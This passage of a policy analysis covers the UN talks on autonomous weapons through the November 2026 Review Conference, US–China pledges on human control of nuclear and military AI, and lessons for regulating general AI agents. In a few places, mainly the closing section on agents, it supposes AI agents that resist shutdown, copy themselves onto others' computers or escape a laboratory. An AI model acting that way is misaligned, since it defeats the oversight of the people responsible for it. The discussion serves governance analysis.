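Stigma depends on people connecting a weapon with its victims. Campaigners could show an injured child and the kind of mine responsible, and mines have hardly any civilian use to weigh against the harm. With general agents, the same software might manage a hospital's supplies and plan an attack. People could still come to abhor particular conduct, such as an agent resisting shutdown or killing civilians, but it would be difficult to extend that revulsion to general agents as a class.

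The withdrawals are probably the most discouraging evidence about whether a restriction on AI agents would last. Five governments left the mine ban treaty to regain the option of using a weapon that at least three of their armies had recently said they could do without. A general AI agent could be far more useful to an army than a mine, so a government that feared an attack would have even more reason to leave a treaty restricting agents.

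## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. A majority wants binding rules, but several of the states that build the weapons do not. The dispute resembles the earlier one over landmines, when campaigners pursued a ban outside the CCW after its members failed to agree on one. At a Review Conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

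### From informal meetings to a draft text

The parties held short informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, at which diplomats mostly listened to lawyers, engineers and officers. In December 2016 they created a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, its members are national delegations. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. At the Review Conference of 2021, supporters of a treaty tried unsuccessfully to start negotiations.

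In 2023 the parties gave the expert group a more definite task, which was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group would draft the elements of a possible treaty and leave open whether there would be one. The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that this text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view.

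The last session opened on 31 August 2026 with 30 hours of meeting time left. A South Korean participant from a peace group described the session in the OhmyNews article *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. On the final day the parties moved into closed talks that lasted until about three in the morning. The group's report is dated 4 September.

### Consensus among 128 parties

The CCW has 128 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The parties do not vote; the chair proposes a text and adopts it if no party objects. Chile's delegate argued in September that consensus means building common ground and is not the same as unanimity. That fairly describes the spirit of the rule, but a single party can still block a text if it persists in objecting.

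Each government decides separately whether to join each protocol. Israel, for example, has never joined the one on incendiary weapons. So Russia or the United States could in principle allow a protocol on autonomous weapons to be adopted and then ignore it. But they have reasons to block one, because it would bind some of their allies and suppliers and make the weapons harder to defend in public, just as the landmine ban made landmines harder to defend even for states that never signed it.

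Because the rule lets one delegation end the process, negotiators look for wording that the most reluctant delegation will accept, and supporters of strong rules make concessions before they get anything in return.

### What the expert group's text would prohibit and regulate

The two-tier text would forbid weapons that nobody could use lawfully and allow the rest within limits. The group had already described such limits in its 2023 report. Where necessary, armies should restrict the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should train the people who use the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final report kept: a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

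The ban adds little to existing law, which already forbids armies to use weapons, autonomous or not, that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The limits also resemble a rule American commanders already follow, Directive 3000.09, which requires an engagement to fit the time and area the commander intended. A protocol on these lines would mostly give governments an agreed reading of the law to use in disputes over particular attacks, without requiring any of them to give up a weapon.

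Russia, the United States and some others weakened the text at the last session, according to Human Rights Watch. The group removed references to design and development, so the text no longer covers laboratory work. It narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war, which leaves out the human rights law that governs police and border guards. It also cut references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The removal of predictability matters most to the Red Cross, because unpredictable weapons are one of the two kinds of autonomous weapon it wants governments to ban.

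Delegates disagreed over whether the definition of the weapons should say "the specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". The choice affects what a person must have selected for a weapon to count as non-autonomous. An operator who picks three particular trucks has chosen a group of specific targets. An operator who tells the machine to attack people in uniform who carry weapons has arguably chosen a specific group of targets, though the machine decides who belongs to it. Pakistan's delegate warned that "the specific group of targets" would therefore leave the second kind of system outside the definition. The Red Cross, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh sided with Pakistan, but the group kept that wording.

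The phrase is close to one in the American directive, which treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. What the definition covers depends on how specific a group has to be, and the delegates did not settle that. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", fits this outcome.

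### Human control and human judgment

The argument over the role people should play in attacks began before the expert group was formed. In 2013 campaigners began to demand "meaningful human control" over each attack. American officials have preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase from their own directive, because a commander can exercise judgment when launching a weapon and then leave it alone, while control seems to require that somebody can still intervene.

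In September 2026 each side seemed to have adopted the other's preferred term. The draft referred to "human judgment and control". The United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control" to come first, while Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep the original order. Egypt's delegate argued that control means something only if somebody has first exercised judgment, and that if control came first, an army could claim to comply by fitting the machine with a safety device. The final text reads "control and human judgment".

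The word "human" covers both nouns in the old phrase but only "judgment" in the new one. The new phrase therefore allows control to come from a timer or a software boundary, with no person watching. The American position is consistent if the phrase is read this way.

After several days of pressure, Ireland and Norway got a new sentence in exchange. It provides that, "[r]egardless of how control is exercised", human beings must use judgment to determine which measures the law requires, and must put those measures into practice. The Korean participant read this to mean that a commander would have to take concrete steps, such as limiting a drone's area and time of flight or making sure that it can stop if civilians appear. The last step is difficult with a drone that has lost its link. The sentence does not forbid such a drone, but it would give a lawyer grounds to ask what the commander did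 about this beforehand.

### The United States and Russia

American governments of both parties have held that existing law is enough and that autonomy might reduce civilian deaths, for instance by making weapons more accurate. The United States made this case in a 2018 working paper. In 2023 the Biden administration went somewhat further and, with several allies, proposed draft articles to the expert group, though these largely restated existing law. The Trump administration has moved the other way. At the November 2026 conference, the United States proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding instrument.

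Russia argues that the law of war already covers these weapons and that each state should decide for itself how to keep people in control. It has also insisted that the talks belong in the CCW, where it has a veto, and has used procedure to slow them down. In March 2022 it prevented the expert group from opening formally, so the delegates had to meet informally, and it did much the same in November 2026.

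The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that campaigners suggested to AFP that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The V2U drones that Ukrainian specialists have taken apart make this plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia opposed a treaty for years before the V2U existed.

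### China's narrow ban

China is the only one of the three largest military powers to have said that it favours a ban. In April 2018 it told the expert group that it wanted a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not against their development. Its working papers then defined the weapons in question by five features:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No person intervenes or controls it at any point in its task.
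- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It attacks regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

In a 2022 paper China described weapons like this as "unacceptable" and other autonomous weapons as acceptable if they remain under human control.

The ban covers only weapons that have all five features. V2U specimens without a modem have the first three, but the drone does not attack at random, and there is no sign that it learns new abilities in flight. A Chinese copy of it would therefore be acceptable. A ship's gun that shoots at missiles is also outside the ban, because the crew can switch it off.

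A weapon with all five features would attack anything, could not be stopped and would keep changing in ways its owners did not foresee, so no army would want one. China could therefore give up the whole prohibited class without weakening its military, while appearing more willing than the United States to accept a ban.

On a more generous reading, China may have wanted a minimum on which everyone could agree, and in September 2026 it sided with Ireland and Brazil on the order of "judgment" and "control". But it has abstained on the main General Assembly resolution, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". That ambiguity would let China criticise American weapons while building its own.

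### Israel, India and Ukraine

Israel has long argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and that existing law is sufficient. It abstained on the 2023 resolution and has voted against later ones. Its forces used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Software that proposes targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, so most of the rules under discussion would not apply to it. An army that depends on such software may still worry that new rules would lead to limits on it.

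India's ambassador chaired the expert group in its first two years, yet India has called a binding treaty premature. It has also objected to moving the subject to the General Assembly, where it would lose its veto. India fears that rules written now would preserve the lead of countries that already have the technology. It has long refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for similar reasons.

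Ukraine has the strongest immediate need for autonomous weapons, and its government has also asked for rules on them. In September 2025 President Zelenskyy told the General Assembly that global rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible because Ukraine would gain from a rule that also bound Russia. It would lose from a rule that bound only Ukraine, and after its experience with the landmine treaty, it is unlikely to accept one during the war.

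### The treaty states and the Red Cross

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations before the November conference. Austria, Brazil and Chile had made a similar proposal in 2018. None of the seven countries is a large producer of autonomous weapons, so they would give up little under a treaty. They argue that the law of war was written for human decisions, and that general principles will not prevent states from drifting into automated killing while diplomats debate how the principles apply. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

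Since 2021 the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For all others it wants limits on targets, time, area and scale, and enough supervision for people to intervene. Its basic concern is that the person who switches on such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Without that knowledge, the person cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians, as the law requires before an attack.

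A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new law and would have real military effect. It would forbid the "Terminator mode" test that a Ukrainian drone maker described, but allow a drone that hunts for empty tanks. But tanks have crews and trucks have drivers, so negotiators would have to decide whether aiming at a vehicle counts as aiming at the people inside. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

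Drones caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties that the UN counted in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to Mother Jones. This figure reflects the harm done by cheap drones, some of them semi-autonomous, and a protocol on fully autonomous weapons would probably have covered few of the strikes. Campaigners nonetheless cite such figures as evidence of urgency.

### The votes in the General Assembly

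The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. They do not bind states, but the votes show where governments stand. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
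| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

AFP attributed the October 2026 vote to the General Assembly, while the Red Cross placed it in the First Committee. The Red Cross account fits the calendar, because the full Assembly votes again in December, with slightly different totals. The nine states that abstained in October included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

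The resolutions have kept about 160 votes while becoming more demanding, which is an achievement for the treaty states. In 2023 governments asked the secretary-general to collect their views, and by 2026 they were calling for negotiations. The largest loss is the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and has voted against since 2025. India opposed the 2023 resolution but has not voted against one since.

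The 163 votes overstate the support for a binding treaty. By September 2026, 76 states had backed negotiations on the basis of the expert group's work, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, 55 percent of its members. According to press reports in November, nearly 100 states favoured binding rules soon. Britain, Japan and South Korea voted for the 2023 resolution, but diplomats later counted all three among the states that resisted binding rules in Geneva. A government risks little by voting for negotiations in New York when another state will block them in Geneva.

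### Five days in November

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November and stopped before noon because Russia blocked the agenda, objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, moved the talks into closed informal meetings, where they stayed for most of the week. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that late on Friday the delegates lost their hall to technicians preparing the opening ceremony of the world chess championship and crowded into a smaller room upstairs.

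The table follows the most detailed account of the drafting, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" |
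| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly codifies existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30. A group of governmental experts will work for two years and report in 2028. According to A News, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Thöni told reporters that the parties would decide only at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. The conference did not review the convention itself, which was its formal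 purpose. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called that particularly unfortunate at a time of growing wars.

Nakamitsu also called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

"Elaborate" is a weaker verb than "negotiate", but UN bodies have produced treaties under mandates that used it. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty five years later. The bigger concession in the November mandate is that it calls only for an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, whereas the cybercrime mandate specified a convention.

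### How far Russia was responsible

Accounts differed on which states opposed an agreement. On the last scheduled day, Euronews' headline, *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), named only Russia. Løvold's headline named Russia and the United States. Reuters, as relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, listed the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

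There is good evidence for blaming Russia alone on one question, whether to start negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda and kept out the observers. An anonymous diplomat told AFP during the talks that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. In the last hours Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the other delegations removed both terms. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

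By then, however, negotiators had already reduced binding rules to a possibility. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" and Germany an "international instrument". Meyer told journalists that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

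Without Russia, the conference would probably have agreed at about two in the morning to negotiate an instrument of undecided legal status, but probably not a treaty. Russia kept a stronger verb and an explicit mention of prohibitions out of the text. A wider group of states, of which the United States was the most important, had already blocked a commitment to negotiate a treaty. This account relies mostly on Løvold and on anonymous diplomats, who had reasons to present themselves as flexible. It may also understate other states' opposition, because a state that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another state blocks it.

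The talks have made progress on a text but have stalled on legal limits. The parties have moved from listening to experts, to principles, to the elements of a text, and now to drafting an instrument, and each step took three to five years. On the most important question, whether any state will be legally bound to give up anything, they are where they were in 2014, and the United States has become more hostile since 2023. If the 2028 report again leaves the legal status open, there will be a stronger case for calling the talks stalled.

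### Three ways forward

If the expert group finishes on time, the parties could adopt a weak instrument by consensus in 2028. It would restate the law of war, call for limits on time and area, and let each state decide the form of human control. All the large powers might accept it, particularly if it isn't binding. North Korea and Iran would be outside it because they have not joined the CCW. Even if it were binding, each party could choose not to ratify it. Its main benefit would be common definitions, including the loose one about groups of targets, and a later, stronger treaty might have to work around them.

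Willing governments could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as they did for landmines in Ottawa and cluster munitions in Oslo. Løvold favours this, and the Greek news site InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for it. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out. China, India, Turkey and South Korea probably would too, and Ukraine would be unlikely to join while at war. The treaty would then affect most of the armies that now use or build autonomous weapons only through stigma and the loss of some suppliers.

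The General Assembly could convene negotiations and adopt a treaty by vote. It did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus, and with the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Every state may take part, so opponents could still try to dilute the text, but none could veto it. The same large powers would stay out of a strong treaty. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. The Arms Trade Treaty did a little better, since China joined it in 2020, but the United States signed it and never ratified it.

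The second and third routes differ mostly in legitimacy and speed, and neither gets a holdout to join. The treaty states' concessions in November suggest that many of them still prefer a weak agreement that includes Russia and the United States to a strong one without them. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they had feared leaving with nothing.

### What this implies for talks on general agents

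Autonomous weapons are easier to define than AI agents, because the weapon does one thing and for any attack one can ask whether a person or a machine chose the target. Delegates still needed more than a decade to agree on a description, and it may leave out machines that choose targets among people in uniform.

A general agent has no single function of that kind. Governments would have to describe it by how many kinds of task it can do and how many steps it takes before a person approves the next one. Both are matters of degree, so the September dispute over targets could recur. Governments could disagree, for example, over whether a headquarters that tells an agent to keep a division supplied has approved a specific task or only a type of task. An army that wanted to keep the agent would say that an officer had approved the task and that the break-in on the enemy network was part of carrying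 it out. The phrase "control and human judgment" would be just as useful to the army, because "human" describes only "judgment" and software limits on the agent would count as control.

The deletions from the expert group's text would do more damage in a treaty on agents. Rules on use can be enough for a drone, which is harmless to outsiders until somebody launches it, but a general agent may break out of a laboratory during testing, so rules are needed most at the design and development stages. Predictability and traceability are also central to trust in an agent, and the United States and Russia would not accept those words even for weapons. The CCW would be the wrong place for talks on agents anyway, because it covers conventional weapons and most general agents would not be weapons.

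Negotiators might do better to forbid conduct than to define a class of systems. A government can object to an agent that copies itself to other people's computers or resists shutdown without first deciding whether the agent is general. Two of China's five conditions, that nobody can stop the system and that it develops abilities people did not expect, come close to what AI safety researchers fear from general agents. They might have some value as separate prohibitions, but because China requires a system to meet all five conditions, its definition would permit any agent with an off switch, even if the switch failed when somebody needed it.

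## Nuclear command, military AI and the US–China talks

The United States and China have publicly agreed on one limit to military AI. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the pledge in their accounts of the meeting. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had spent months urging China and Russia to match it.

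### What the nuclear statement covers

The pledge covers only the decision whether to use nuclear weapons. It is a political statement that does not define human control or provide a way to check whether either side keeps its word.

It also leaves out most of what happens before the decision. The 2022 commitment by the three Western powers was wider and required human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Biden and Xi did not mention informing the decision. Under their statement, software could therefore detect incoming missiles, judge whether an attack was real and recommend a response, and the decision would still count as human-controlled even if the president acted on a software error.

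Such mistakes have happened with much simpler machines. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer who has watched a better system give correct warnings for years may find it harder to doubt one.

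The statement also does not cover conventional operations that could lead to nuclear war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an autonomous attack on a DF-26 unit might unintentionally destroy nuclear weapons. An AI agent that broke into an early-warning network could also cause a crisis.

### Why the pledge was cheap

Neither leader wanted to delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons. Control of these weapons is probably the greatest power a president or party leader has, so Drexler's point that senior people want to keep their authority applies most strongly here.

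Speed is also a weaker reason to remove people from nuclear decisions than from air defence. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so faster software leaves the president more of that time to decide. For example, if detecting the missile, assessing the warning and sending orders to the launch crews take 20 minutes, the president has 10. If software cuts those steps to 10 minutes, the president has 20. Gwern's argument applies when each side is trying to act before the other. A country with missile submarines at sea has less need to act first, since it can still retaliate after a first strike.

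This reasoning is weaker for missiles launched from a nearby submarine, which may arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. The Pentagon also reports that China is preparing to launch its silo-based missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. That would put Chinese leaders under time pressure they used to avoid. They could respond by improving their warning systems and still make the launch decision themselves.

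China has been much less willing to accept limits on its arsenal. It has more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and wants both countries to make large cuts before it accepts any limit, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. A limit on warhead numbers would constrain China's building programme, whereas the Lima pledge required no change to it.

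### Repetition since 2024, and Russia's position

Neither government appears to have withdrawn the pledge. In December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence law the related principle that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The next administration was less willing to accept international texts on the subject, and in late 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The vote is weak evidence of a change in policy, because a government can oppose such a resolution and still keep people in control.

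The closest thing to a repetition came in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in major military actions. That plainly includes a nuclear launch, but Bessent was describing a conversation, and the Chinese account of it was much vaguer.

Russia has made no comparable public pledge and voted against the 2025 resolution. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, often known as the "Dead Hand", designed to allow retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. In most accounts, sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions, but a small crew in a bunker makes the final decision. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo meant to cross an ocean. It would probably have to navigate for long periods without radio contact, which raises the lost-link problem.

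Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. Press accounts of the declaration mention no rule on AI in nuclear command.

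### What the Chinese armed forces want from AI

Chinese military writers expect "informatized" warfare, which relies on networks and precision missiles, to give way to "intelligentized" warfare, which uses AI in sensing, planning, command and weapons. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan, the Communist Party called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces and of ways to counter them.

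Procurement notices give a better idea of what units are trying to buy than doctrine, which is evidence of what leaders want. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private companies and universities outside the traditional state arms industry. The notices cover only unclassified purchases, so the most sensitive programmes are probably missing, and an award does not show that the product works or that soldiers use it.

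There is also good evidence that the PLA is interested in open language models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military question-answering system built on Meta's Llama. Chinese models have since become more prominent. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

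The performance claims are more doubtful. Reuters described a DeepSeek-based system at Xi'an Technological University whose developers said it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. That speed is little evidence that the assessments were good. Even if they were, the system would be a service for planners, like most of what the Pentagon buys.

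Drone swarms are a larger part of the Chinese demand. In January 2026 state television reported that one soldier had supervised more than 200 drones in a test. If the drones divided the work among themselves, the test went well beyond the small swarm experiments in Ukraine. But a state broadcast is not reliable evidence of how the drones would perform against an enemy with jammers.

The Chinese research closest to a general agent is an experimental "virtual commander", which the *South China Morning Post* described in 2024. Researchers at the PLA's National Defence University confined the program to the laboratory, where it took a senior commander's place in computer war games and made decisions without human help. The project shows interest in automating high-level command, but war games have fixed rules and mistakes in them do little harm, so success in one does not mean the program could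 run a real campaign.

The PLA's criticism of its own officers helps explain that interest. Official commentaries have long included complaints that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or deal with surprises. An army with little recent combat experience might see AI advice as a substitute for seasoned officers. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who says the PLA wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its opponents.

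The party's insistence on controlling the army, however, is a reason to limit AI's autonomy. Xi has spent years purging generals he distrusts, and he would have reason to distrust a machine that makes its own strategic choices. The likely result is strong demand for AI in targeting, planning and drones, with political leaders reluctant to let it make the most important decisions. This is close to Drexler's prediction.

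### The political declaration and the responsible-AI summits

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding, and it largely follows American policy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

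The first draft included a pledge of human control over nuclear decisions. The United States removed the pledge before opening the document for endorsement in November 2023, perhaps so that states without nuclear weapons could sign a text about their own forces.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same year. The summits' final texts are also voluntary.

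| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was general, and later texts became more specific as the large powers dropped out. In September 2024 China declined the Seoul blueprint, which included human control over nuclear use, but two months later it affirmed that principle with Biden. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the promise directly to another nuclear power. At A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, according to Reuters. Delegates told the agency that uncertainty about US–European relations had made some governments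 hesitate.

China still endorses international rules in general terms. The Egyptian outlet Elbalad News reported that in November 2026 China's foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. China takes a similar position on autonomous weapons, favouring a ban so narrow that it would not have to give up anything useful.

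### The September 2026 summit

American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks then lapsed. They resumed as part of wider economic talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that Bessent had discussed an emergency hotline and that both sides wanted a common view of major risks such as runaway AI agents.

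After the summit, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House called this the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the presidents had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. China called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, though the difference in names probably matters little. InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share.

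VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, suggested that it would likely be used if an AI agent gained unauthorized access to computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which reports to pass on and appoint technical staff to handle them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

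The channel's value depends on whether the other side believes the message. Suppose China finds an American agent in its power grid and thinks there is a 20% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If Washington always reports accidents, but would send a false report of an accident after only half of its deliberate attacks, then a report lowers the chance of a deliberate attack to about 11%:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.11

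If Washington would always call an attack an accident, China learns nothing from the report and the chance stays at 20%. Technical details that help China remove the agent would be more convincing, because an attacker would not want to share them. But those details might also reveal how the agent works, and armed forces would be especially reluctant to disclose that. The channel therefore suits an agent that escapes from a company better than one that escapes from a military.

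### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not list weapons or military planning among the topics.

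Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the exchange took place by November if a talk between presidents counts. Accounts of the summit describe their conversation and general promises of cooperation, but there is no good evidence that officials held a working session of the dialogue, with the technical exchange that Bessent had described.

According to the American side, the presidents did discuss military use. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

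A rule that a person must take part in every military decision AI makes would bar a ship's gun from firing at missiles on its own, so the US and Chinese navies would have to change how they defend themselves. A rule that a person must be involved only in launching a major operation would let a general approve a campaign and leave an AI agent to run it, which would permit nearly everything that either army is known to want. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the similar question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

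The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but the account does not mention military use (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The presidents may have discussed military use and China may have chosen a vaguer phrase, or Bessent may have reported a general remark as something more definite. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

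The people in charge of the dialogue also make military limits less likely. Bessent set it up with He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic policy, and neither man commands forces or buys weapons. Defence officials meet separately. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

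### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the people building the most advanced models want governments to go further. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to coordinate and countries to cooperate on the speed of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and asked researchers to change course, but he did not specifically call for a slowdown.

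Trump has refused to slow AI down. He told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. A day after meeting Xi, he announced that they would create "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are a bilateral promise that each government interprets for itself.

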